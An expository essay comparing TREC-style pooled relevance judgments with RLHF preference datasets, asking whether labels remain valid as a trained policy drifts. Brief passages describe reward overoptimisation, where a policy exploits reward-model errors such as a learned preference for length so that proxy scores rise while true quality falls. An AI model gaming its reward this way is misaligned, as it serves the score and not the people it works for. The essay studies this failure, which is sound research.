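# Whether Preference Datasets Stay Valid Once the Policy Drifts Away from Them

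## Labelled pools in search evaluation and in language model training

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses from a language model and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers use it to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. As training changes the language model, the responses the reward model has to score become less like the ones people labelled. The question is how long the labels stay useful once that happens.

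Information retrieval researchers have faced a version of this question for decades. They score new search systems with human judgments of documents that older systems found, and they have debated when that works.

### How a search test collection comes about

A test collection has a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The Cranfield 2 experiments of the 1960s, which established the method, used only 1,400 documents, so the judgments could cover all of them. People cannot judge every document for every query when there are half a million documents and a few hundred queries. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since the early 1990s, made pooling the standard alternative.

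Each participating system submits a run, which is a ranked list of up to about 1,000 documents for each query. The organisers take the top of each run down to a fixed pool depth, traditionally 100, and merge these lists into a pool, removing duplicates. A human assessor then reads every document in the pool, without knowing which systems retrieved it, and marks it relevant or not. Documents outside the pool stay unjudged, and standard scoring software counts them as not relevant. The collection from TREC's 2004 Robust track has about 528,000 documents and some 1,250 judgments per query, so assessors read roughly one document in 420 for each query.

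The most common score in this literature is average precision (AP). Precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. AP is the average, over all relevant documents, of the precision at each one's rank, counting zero for any the system missed.

Suppose the assessors found three relevant documents for a query. System A returns two of them, at ranks 1 and 3, so its AP is (1/1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or 0.56. System B returns all three, at ranks 1, 2 and 6, so its AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6) / 3, or 0.83. Now suppose the document A returned at rank 2 is also relevant but was never judged. With four relevant documents, A's AP rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.75, and B's falls to 0.63 because B did not return the fourth. A now scores higher than B, even though every judgment the assessors made was correct.

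Evaluators mostly care about that order. They compare two rankings of the same systems using Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, then divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give -1. With five systems there are ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (9 - 1) / 10 = 0.8.

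Tau can be high even when there is a large error about one system. Voorhees gave an example in the 2020 talk *Building Reusable Test Collections*, from TREC-COVID, a search evaluation on pandemic literature. When the first-round runs were scored by mean AP with the first round's judgments, and again with the second round's added, the two rankings had a tau of 0.95, but one run moved 19 places. The talk also distinguishes a fair collection, which has no bias against the systems that helped build it, from a reusable one, which is also fair to systems that did not. Developers of a novel system, one that contributed nothing to the pool, need a reusable collection but usually have no way to prove that they have one.

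### How preference labels become a reward

OpenAI researchers used the basic RLHF recipe to train models that summarise text in 2020, and the company's InstructGPT model made it standard in 2022. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example questions and answers to get an initial policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers sample responses from the policy, ask people to compare them, and train a reward model on the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

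The number of responses per prompt has varied. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked labellers to choose the best of four responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of summaries drawn from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written references and various baselines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT team, 2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

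To get from "A beat B" to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of four gives 98%.

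Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work through a real pair. Someone asked several chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer. For each such pair the reward model pays a loss of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

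The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. In the second case, training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Summed over the dataset, this amounts to a logistic regression on differences between responses.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT team had to pick a zero point by hand, so they shifted the scores until human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it will score any text, including text unlike anything in the preference dataset.

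### Policy drift

Policy drift is the growing difference between the current policy and the models whose outputs people labelled. Ziegler and colleagues saw the danger in 2019: a reward model trained on samples from the initial policy suffers "a large distributional shift" once it has to score samples from a very different one. To hold the policy back they subtracted a penalty from the reward, and most later work has kept it:

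R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the current policy, π₀ is the initial policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a response that has become ten times more likely since training began, the penalty is β × 2.3 points. The average log ratio over responses from the current policy is the KL divergence of the current policy from the initial one, the standard measure of drift.

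Suppose that for some prompt the initial policy writes a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and training reverses these proportions. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues described the second purpose as keeping the policy near "the range where r is valid", but nobody had measured where that range ended. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not whether the reward model is wrong about the outputs the policy now produces.

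Current practice is more complicated than this recipe. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, and a growing part of their reinforcement learning uses answers that a program can check instead of preference labels. When developers gather fresh comparisons between rounds, each batch of labels has to stay valid over less policy drift. Labelling a single dataset once and using it throughout is cheaper, but those labels have to stay valid over all of the drift.

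### Where the two fields match and where they do not

The resemblance is partly a family one. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward modelling to "learning to rank", a line of work that trained search engines on human relevance judgments and clicks. The parts line up like this:

| Search evaluation | RLHF | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Prompt | Hardly at all |
| Document | Response | A document exists before anyone searches; a response exists only once a policy writes it |
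| Run | Policy | A run is a fixed list; a policy is a distribution that can produce new samples forever |
| Pool depth, traditionally 100 per run | Responses labelled per prompt, often 2 to 9 | Assessors judge documents one at a time; labellers compare responses with each other |
| Novel system | Drifted policy | Outsiders build the novel system; the drifted policy grows out of the labelled one |

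A document collection is finite, so with enough money someone could judge all 528,000 documents for a query, but no budget would cover every response a language model could write. Ziegler and colleagues used a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in their simplest tasks, had it write just 24 of them. That already allows about 10^113 different continuations, and without a length limit the number is infinite.

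The fields also treat unlabelled items differently. Search evaluation scores them as zero, which is crude, but evaluators can see how often this happens by counting the unjudged results in a system's top ten. If eight are unjudged, precision over those ten cannot exceed 0.2, however good the system is. A reward model instead extrapolates from the responses it was trained on and gives an unlabelled response an ordinary-looking score, with nothing to mark it as a guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives response length as an example of how this can go wrong. If longer answers tended to win in the dataset, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and then reward a policy for writing answers far longer than any that were labelled.

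The zero rule, which counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, tends to give too low a score to a search system that finds good documents nobody has judged. Extrapolating from labelled responses to unlabelled ones can err in either direction, and a policy in training has many opportunities to find responses that are scored too high.

### What it would mean for labels to stay valid

People can mean at least three things when they call a preference dataset "still valid," and they often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

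A claim that a preference dataset stays valid may mean that its labels are still right about the pairs they cover. Policy drift doesn't affect this kind of validity. If a person preferred an answer naming Ramaphosa as South Africa's president to one naming Zuma, no later change in a language model makes that label wrong. The label will be out of date once South Africa has a new president, and a different labeller might choose differently. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their own training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but the experiment changed the labellers and not the policy, so it provides little evidence about drift.

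A stronger claim is that the labels still rank new policies correctly. Search evaluators need a pool to rank systems correctly, and accurate individual labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The sets of documents that two assessors judge relevant to the same query typically overlap by only about 60%, yet experiments since 2000 have repeatedly found that swapping one assessor's judgments for another's leaves the ranking of systems almost unchanged, with a tau above 0.9. In the AP example above, the ranking was wrong even though every judgment was right.

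The most demanding claim is that the labels still give a sound training signal. A reward model could rank two finished policies correctly on average while overrating a trick that neither uses much. That error is harmless when comparing the two policies, but not in training, because the next update may train the policy to use the trick.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that more labels on the initial policy's responses will not fix this. A reward model fitted to those responses makes the best compromise it can on them. Once the policy has moved, a different compromise would generally fit better, even if the original model had been trained on unlimited labels. The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly, since otherwise one set of scores would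 be best everywhere. That assumption seems safe, but the argument does not establish how large the loss is.

### Incomplete labels, biased labels and coverage

All of these datasets are incomplete because they miss some relevant documents or good responses. Incompleteness alone is often tolerable. If the missing items are a random draw, the remaining labels still represent the whole, with noise that statistical methods can handle. Biased judgments are worse because they miss some kinds of item more than others, and collecting more labels the same way repeats the bias.

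One way to reduce the judging needed to build a pool is to keep drawing documents from whichever run has lately produced the most relevant ones. Voorhees described a simulation of this method with about 300 judgments per query. For a query with 324 known relevant documents, one run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so the method kept drawing from it, and a third of the relevant documents in the resulting set came from that run. The method found many relevant documents but produced an unfair test. Voorhees concluded that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible one. People building preference datasets can make the same mistake, since even a hundred thousand comparisons between one model's outputs cover only that model's outputs.

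For RLHF, the useful concept is coverage, which is how well the labelled data represents the kinds of output that the current policy produces. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) sets out the strictest formal version, which places a fixed limit on how many times likelier any response to any prompt can be under the policy than under the distribution that supplied the data. A weaker version applies this limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting point.

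Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how large a reward model's error can become when the labelled data covers the current policy's outputs poorly. The model's average error on those outputs can reach, but not exceed, C times its typical (root-mean-square) error on the labelled distribution. C is the root mean square, over the labelled data, of the ratio of each output's probability under the current policy to its probability in the labelled data. A mismatch between the labelled prompts and the prompts used later can also raise C.

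In the toy case, where long answers went from 10% to 90%, C is about 2.8. If training instead takes a policy from using an odd format in one of every thousand answers to using it in half, C is 15.8, although the KL divergence is 2.76, only about 1 higher than in the toy case. If the reward model's typical error on labelled data is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error is at most 0.14 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. These are worst cases, and the real error may be far smaller. But a modest rise in KL can come with a severe loss of coverage, so a limit on drift is an imperfect substitute for having relevant labels.

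In theory, coverage never fails completely. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so the ratios always exist. In practice, a dataset of 30,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no example of a response that the initial policy would write once in a billion tries.

### The competing views

Researchers in the two fields have drawn quite different conclusions about what to do:

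- A deep pool from varied systems stays usable long after its makers have moved on, a claim that a 2022 re-judging of the TREC-8 collection tested on modern neural search systems.
- A pool puts systems at a disadvantage when they work differently from the ones that built it, however careful the judging was.
- Labels go stale with the policy, so developers should keep labelling the current model's own outputs.
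- Old labels can still serve if statistics corrects for how the sample arose, through inferred measures in search and importance weights in RLHF.
- Scores deserve trust only in the region that people have judged, and evaluation and training should both stay inside it.
- A capable model can supply the labels that people never gave.

People who share one of these positions can still disagree on two further questions. The first is whether tests on the labelled data can reveal the failure at all. The second is whether training against the labels causes a worse problem than any search evaluation has faced. The overoptimisation curves suggest that it does, since they show the reward model's score rising while true quality falls.

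## The case that a deep and varied pool stays usable

Search evaluators who still use old test collections argue that assessors who judge a deep pool from varied systems find enough of the relevant documents, and that the ones they miss lower every system's score by about the same amount. A new system might then lose a little credit for retrieving relevant documents nobody has judged, but still be ranked correctly. If preference data works the same way, developers can label the outputs of many models once and keep using the labels as the policy drifts.

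### The leave-out-uniques test

One way to check the claim is to wait for new systems and judge what they find. In August 1998 Zobel, in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, used a quicker one, which was to take a run that had helped build a pool and score it as if it had not. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call this the leave-out-uniques test. It works as follows:

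1. Score the run with the official judgments.
2. List the relevant documents that entered the pool through this run alone.
3. Delete them from the judgments, so that they count as not relevant, as they would have if the run had never taken part.
4. Score the run again and note the change.
5. Do the same for every other run in the pool and average the changes.

Suppose the assessors know of four relevant documents for a query, and a run returns three of them, at ranks 1, 2 and 5. Its AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 0) / 4, or 0.65. If no other run found the document at rank 2, step 3 deletes it from the relevant set. The run then has two of the three remaining relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 5, and its AP for this query falls by 28%, to (1/1 + 2/5 + 0) / 3, or 0.47.

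The average changes on real collections were far smaller. Zobel measured 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. Research groups often submit several similar runs, so few documents are found by only one run. Later evaluators therefore made the test stricter by deleting every relevant document that only one group's runs had found. The average change was still only 0.8% for the main TREC-8 collection and 1.1% for a web collection from TREC-9. Switching assessors can change scores by that much, so researchers treated these changes as noise and the collections as reusable. The average change was larger for two cross-language collections, at 6.3% (TREC-8) and 8.0% (TREC 2001), and Buckley and colleagues advised caution with them whenever a run has many unjudged documents near the top of its ranking.

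Zobel found that the pools missed many relevant documents and that evaluators were overestimating recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. But according to slides from NIST, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, although they clustered heavily in some queries. The judgments were therefore incomplete but not noticeably biased.

The test can miss bias in the pool. If all the runs come from similar systems, they retrieve the same documents, so hardly any run has unique ones and the average change is close to zero however biased the pool is. An average can also hide one badly underrated run, as later happened with the AQUAINT collection of 2005. So while a bad result proves that there is a problem, a good one is only weak evidence that the pool will work for a kind of system that did not exist when it was built.

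### Re-judging TREC-8

The TREC-8 collection, from 1999, has 50 queries and about 525,000 documents from two newspapers and two US government sources. Forty-one groups submitted 129 runs. NIST pooled the top 100 documents from 71 of those runs, and assessors made 86,830 judgments, or about 1,740 per query. Two decades later, some researchers doubted that such a pool could be fair to neural search systems. Neural systems can match a query to a document that shares none of its words, so they might retrieve relevant documents that no 1999 system would have found.

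Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* by producing five new runs. Two used BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, and one of these also expanded the query with words from the first results (RM3). The other three used neural models. monoBERT reorders the documents that BM25 finds, TCT-ColBERT compares a numerical representation of each whole passage with one of the query, and uniCOIL learns a weight for each word.

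The team pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 of the old runs that had not contributed in 1999. New assessors, who did not know which system had retrieved what, read the 3,842 documents that had no judgment yet. They marked 158 as relevant, about 4%. For 18 of the 50 queries, they found no new relevant documents.

The team then ranked all 134 runs twice, once with the original judgments and once with the new ones added. The tau between the two rankings was 0.9933 for mean AP and 0.9991 for precision over the top ten results. Since 134 runs make 8,911 pairs, about 30 pairs changed order under mean AP and about four under precision.

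These taus prove less than they seem to, because 129 of the 134 runs date from 1999 and largely determine the result. The positions of the five new runs are better evidence:

| Run | Mean AP, original judgments | Rank of 134 | Mean AP, expanded judgments | Rank of 134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best manual run (1999) | 0.469 | 1 | 0.459 | 1 |
| Best automatic run (1999) | 0.330 | 11 | 0.326 | 11 |
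| BM25 + RM3 | 0.275 | 50 | 0.272 | 50 |
| monoBERT | 0.273 | 52 | 0.272 | 51 |
| BM25 | 0.252 | 76 | 0.250 | 74 |
| uniCOIL | 0.234 | 85 | 0.233 | 84 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.221 | 96 | 0.220 | 96 |

None of the systems moved more than two places in the ranking. The neural systems found relevant documents that nobody had judged, but too few to matter. monoBERT and TCT-ColBERT found the most, with 23 each, or fewer than one for every two queries.

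System rankings on single queries were less stable. On topic 432 (TREC calls its queries topics), assessors found four relevant documents beyond the 28 already known. The tau for that query was 0.885, the lowest of the 50, and monoBERT rose 53 places, although its AP rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0188. Nearly all automatic systems did so badly on this query that a tiny gain was enough to overtake dozens of them. This instability matters for studying why a system fails on a particular query, though not for comparing systems over all 50.

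### What the manual runs added

Thirteen of the 129 runs submitted in 1999 were manual, meaning that a person intervened, whether by adjusting a query or by searching and reading for hours. The manual runs did much better than the rest and took the top ten places. Researchers have long credited them for the quality of the TREC-8 pool, and the organisers of NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, made manual runs to strengthen their first pools.

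Voorhees and colleagues tested whether neural systems could have replaced the manual runs. They deleted the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, then built new pools, 100 documents deep, from the five new runs and the automatic runs left out in 1999. Fewer than 100 of the deleted documents turned up in the new pools. TCT-ColBERT found 50 of them, monoBERT 22 and uniCOIL 17, while BM25 with RM3 found two. The neural systems found some documents that only people had found before, but far too few to replace the manual runs.

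Yet removing about a fifth of the 4,728 known relevant documents barely changed the ranking of systems, with a tau of 0.98 for mean AP. The manual runs were so far ahead that they still ranked highest on the documents they shared with the other runs. The old automatic runs had not retrieved the deleted documents in their top 100, so they lost few relevant documents. The three neural runs moved modestly. It is harder to say how much the manual runs mattered, because their main benefit would be to protect new systems that find what only people used to find, and the experiment had just three of those.

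### The "magical" run

The 2022 test cannot rule out that some future system would get an unfair score. Voorhees and colleagues call the output of such a system "magical" and argue that the system is unlikely to exist. On many queries, it would have to find a substantial number of relevant documents that nobody has judged and rank them above most of the known relevant ones. If it ranked them lower, its score from the existing judgments would still be about right. The assessor who wrote each query first did a few trial searches, and TREC aimed for queries with fairly few relevant documents, which made it harder for a system to find many unjudged ones.

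This argument is good, but it depends on the pool having found most of the relevant documents. The paper limits its conclusion to TREC-8 and perhaps its two predecessors, which NIST built the same way. According to the paper, 525,000 documents is a small collection by current standards, TREC-8 was one of the most expensive collections TREC ever built, and "use deep pools over highly effective runs" is not very practical advice for anyone starting a new one.

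The most serious limit is that the neural runs were weak. The team had trained all three models on a different collection and applied them to TREC-8 without any adjustment, and two of them did worse than plain BM25. A weak system is unlikely to be "magical" because it misses most relevant documents, judged or not. Other researchers had already reported stronger neural systems, which beat every original entry in TREC's 2004 Robust track on the same documents. The team concedes that better-adapted models might have found more unjudged relevant documents, and relies on the argument that a "magical" system is unlikely.

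Later work has made the result look harder to repeat. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) describes a cross-language collection designed for reuse in the neural era, with 2.2 to 4.6 million documents per language. Ordinary runs contributed their top 50 documents to the pool and baselines their top 25. To keep the collection reusable, the organisers dropped any query for which an assessor had found more than 20 relevant documents among the first 30. Even so, more than a tenth of the pool was relevant for 10 of 47 queries in Chinese, 7 of 45 in Persian and 11 of 44 in Russian. For those queries in particular, deeper pools kept adding relevant documents, so many more probably remain unjudged.

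*How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) points out that two sets of judgments can rank systems identically, with a tau of 1, while only one of them shows significant differences between the systems. The paper studied cheaper ways of judging and used the full TREC-8 pool as the standard of comparison. But the 2022 test also compared rankings, so it leaves open whether researchers would have drawn the same conclusions about which differences were real.

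### The same claim for preference data

In RLHF, a drifted policy will almost never repeat a labelled response word for word, so the reward model has to learn from the labels what makes a response good. Data from many models should help. If all the responses come from one model, the reward model can fit the labels by learning that model's habits. When they come from many models, the same habit appears in both good and bad responses, so the reward model has to learn quality instead.

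Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a dataset on this principle. They assembled 17 models, from GPT-4 down to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA derivative, and had a random four answer each of 63,967 prompts. They included strong and weak members of the same model family so that one style of writing would occur at several levels of quality. GPT-4 then rated the responses. A reward model trained on these ratings alone agreed with human choices 65.1% of the time on WebGPT, an older OpenAI dataset it had not seen in training, against 62.6% for the best earlier open model. The team also used a reward model built on UltraFeedback to improve a policy called UltraLM. But UltraLM was one of the 17 models, so its improvement is weak evidence about policies from outside the pool.

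*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. The team collected 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 models, none of them a Llama model from Meta, with three to five people judging each pair. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model trained on the English part of the data. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, and it also improved on two other benchmarks. Labels on other models' outputs thus improved a policy that had supplied none of those outputs, which is close to what the optimistic view predicts.

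Several things weaken the evidence. The reward model started from the same Llama model as the policy, so it may have been unusually good at scoring that policy's outputs. Language models judged the benchmarks, and they may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. The reported scores come from the finished policy, so they do not show whether the reward model became less accurate during the policy's training. The experiment also did not include a reward model trained on labels for Llama's own responses, which might have done better.

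### Whether scale helps

Defenders of old pools say that depth matters, which for a dataset most obviously means size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on those 26 million beat every other open reward model, including some with 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks.

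Size alone had not achieved this. In an experiment on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the reward model no better than the small seed dataset had. With checked pairs, it kept improving as the team added more. A reward model trained on just 1.8% of that early version, about 290,000 pairs, beat the previous best open model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while people with search engines, detailed guidelines and AI assistance added 3.2.

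Rankings of search systems barely change when the assessors change, because evaluators average over many queries and most disagreements cancel out. A reward model, by contrast, learns a rule from its labels, and it can learn the wrong one if the labeling is careless.

Some evidence also suggests that a reward model trained on a small dataset collected for a project can predict that project's preference labels better than one trained on a large dataset from elsewhere. In the summarisation study *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a reward model trained on 5,000 of the project's own comparisons predicted its validation labels with 73.4% accuracy, while one trained on 90,000 comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues reached 68.6%. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the gap is uncertain. The datasets differed in both labellers and responses, and the study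 does not show which difference caused the gap.

Some surprising support for the optimistic view comes from data that no policy wrote. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using readers' votes as labels. The models also judged language models' outputs well. In a smaller trial with 800,000 pairs, a model trained only on the mathematics forum did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on all the forums.

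More data also made the WorldPM models rely less on length, a shortcut that people worry about when the policy drifts. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and held up on the others. Errors also fell steadily on test pairs where one response had a planted mistake or missed the point. More data brought no improvement on subjective tests, where people or GPT-4 said which response they liked better. The team suspects that these judges were partly rewarding style. Controlling for style narrowed the gap, but the team could not fully explain it.

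### Leaving one model out

Zobel's test can be adapted to reward models by removing every pair that contains one model's responses, retraining the reward model, and measuring how much less accurate it becomes on that model's responses. For HelpSteer3-Preference, this would take 17 retrainings, each without about an eighth of the pairs if the models contributed equally. The results would show how much accuracy a reward model loses on a policy whose responses are missing from the dataset.

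*RewardBench 2* (2025) comes close to such a test. It compared how reward models built on different language models, and trained on different preference data, ranked the same set of responses. Reward models trained on preference data for Tulu, an open model family, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. The Tulu data included responses sampled from Tulu itself, so the result resembles a search system scoring better where it has contributed to the pool. The effect also has a source that pools lack, because a reward model tends to favour the outputs of the language model it was built on, whatever data it was trained on.

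The paper describes the lean towards a base model as slight, which fits the optimistic view. But it measured how highly the reward models ranked these responses, not whether people would have disagreed with those rankings. Developers had also trained a version of Tulu on the Tulu data, so Tulu may have become better at what those labels reward. Removing one model and retraining would separate these explanations.

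Even a good result would cover only ordinary models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched a large pool of unlabelled prompts for cases where reward models disagree most, and found systematic failures that fixed test sets tend to miss. Variety among models also doesn't guarantee variety in what people want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used prompts that each made a different one of four responses the right choice, and the best of 24 reward models achieved 49.27% accuracy.

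### Human-written responses as manual runs

Manual runs added documents to the TREC-8 pool that no automatic system had found. The closest equivalent in a preference dataset is a response that a person wrote or edited, since it can be better than anything the available models would produce. The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues compared included some of these. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3-Preference have none, because models wrote every response. People improved Skywork's data by checking labels, as TREC assessors do, rather than by writing responses. WorldPM uses forum answers throughout, and its success suggests that a reward model can learn a good deal about quality from human writing.

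But human-written responses can do only part of what manual runs did for search pools. A search pool mainly goes wrong by missing relevant documents, which a skilled searcher can supply. A reward model can also go wrong by overrating bad responses, and good human writing provides few examples of the odd, padded or evasive text that a policy may learn to produce. Edited responses could help more if the dataset keeps the original beside the correction, because the label then marks a specific fault, but they can only cover faults that some model had already made before the editing.

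### Which TREC-8 conditions preference datasets meet

Preference datasets most resemble TREC-8 in the variety of their contributors, and seventeen models or forty sources is a respectable pool. Some of this variety may be illusory, since Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Merging overlapping datasets adds less variety than their number suggests, as does pooling ten runs from similar search systems.

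Preference datasets are shallower than TREC-8, whose assessors judged some 1,740 documents per query. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and HelpSteer3-Preference has two. This probably matters less than it seems, because a reward model can apply what it learns from one prompt to another, as the mathematics forum result shows. A harder problem is that TREC could choose queries with few relevant documents, whereas a request for a short story has unlimited good responses.

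The TREC-8 pool also included runs far better than the neural runs it was later used to score. The best manual run had a mean AP of 0.469, and the best neural run had 0.273. Developers use RLHF, by contrast, to produce a policy better than the models whose outputs people labelled. The more they succeed, the more the reward model has to judge responses better than any it was trained on. The 2022 test did not examine this situation because its neural runs were weak.

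Finally, the judgments did not influence the new search runs, because Voorhees and colleagues submitted the first neural runs they generated, without tuning them or looking at their scores. RLHF, by contrast, trains the policy on the reward model's scores, which can undo an early advantage. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy trained against a purpose-trained reward model peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same step, another policy trained against an off-the-shelf reward model had reached 542.

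## The case that a pool disadvantages systems unlike those that built it

Critics of old pools can accept that TREC-8 is still a fair collection but argue that few collections meet the conditions that made it fair. If the systems that built a pool all favor one kind of document, the relevant documents in the pool will tend to be of that kind, and a system that favors another kind will get no credit for the relevant documents it finds outside the pool. Preference data could have the same weakness if the labels cover only the outputs of a few similar models and the policy starts to write differently from them.

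### The run that exposed the AQUAINT pool

In 2005 NIST built the AQUAINT collection from about 1.03 million newswire articles. It reused 50 queries on which earlier systems had done badly, and for which assessors had already judged documents in an older collection about half the size. The pool combined the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs, rather than the usual 100. NIST still expected a good pool because the runs were unusually varied. Some involved people refining the search, and others drew on the older judgments.

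One of the 50 was sab05ror1, from the company Sabir Research. Most systems start from the words of the query. For each query, sab05ror1 instead took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents assessors had judged relevant in the older collection. It tuned the weights of those terms until they retrieved the old relevant documents well, then searched the new articles with the weighted terms. Its mean AP was 0.90 on the old collection, which it had been tuned on, and 0.266 on the new one, slightly above the median.

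Of the 2,750 documents this middling run put in the pool, 405 were relevant documents that no other run had found. Buckley and colleagues reported in 2007 that no run in the main TREC collections had ever had such a high proportion. Runs with many unique relevant documents had usually been manual and among the best of their year.

When the team deleted those 405 documents for the leave-out-uniques test, the run's mean AP fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a drop of nearly a quarter. The next largest drop was 12%, for a manual run from the University of Maryland that had the highest score in the pool. No other run lost more than 8%, and the average loss was 3.2%. If Sabir had not taken part, a later system of the same kind could have scored about a quarter too low, and its developers would have had no sign of the error in the collection.

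### How title words fill a pool

To find out what had gone wrong, the team compared the relevant documents in the two collections using a measure they called titlestat. It is the share of a query's relevant documents that contain a given word from its title, adjusted for very rare words and averaged over the words in the title and then over all the queries. For example, a query with a two-word title and ten relevant documents has a titlestat of 0.7 if one word appears in nine of the documents and the other in five.

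For the same 50 queries, titlestat was 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT. It was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50. The team thought other explanations, such as the different assessors and mix of document types, were unlikely. Title words should, if anything, have been more common in the older collection, because its documents were longer. A better explanation is that the pool missed many relevant AQUAINT documents that contained few title words. The Sabir run showed that such documents existed, since the 405 relevant documents that only it found had a titlestat of just 0.530.

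A sensible search system ranks documents containing the title words first. Suppose a collection has 40 documents that contain all of them, and every run puts those 40 at the top. With a pool depth of 55, each run has 15 places left for other documents. If the collection doubles in size, it will have about 80 such documents, which will fill all 55 places. Relevant documents that use different words will then fall below the cutoff in nearly every run.

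The rankings fit this account. In the older collection, both the frequency of title words and the chance of a document being relevant had dropped steeply by rank 55. In AQUAINT both were still fairly high at that rank, so the pool stopped while runs were still returning many relevant documents and favouring title words. The gap in titlestat was also unrelated to how many relevant documents a query had, so choosing narrow queries would not have removed it. Zobel's 1998 experiments had suggested that a depth of 50 was enough, but Buckley and colleagues concluded that no fixed depth is, because the depth a pool needs grows with the collection.

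### Why the leave-out test looked reassuring

TREC's terabyte collections of 2004 and 2005 were far larger, with 25 million web pages and pools 85 and 100 documents deep. The organisers expected pooling to fail at that size and were puzzled when it seemed to work. The leave-out test gave an average change of 9.6% for the first collection, which called for some caution, but only 3.9% for the second. A measure that ignores unjudged documents also ranked the systems almost exactly as mean AP did.

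Titlestat, however, was 0.889 for the 2004 collection and 0.898 for the 2005 one, so an average title word appeared in nearly nine out of ten relevant documents. The track required every group to submit a run that used only the title, and many groups worked on speed rather than new ways of searching. Even at rank 1,000, the documents they retrieved contained most of the title words.

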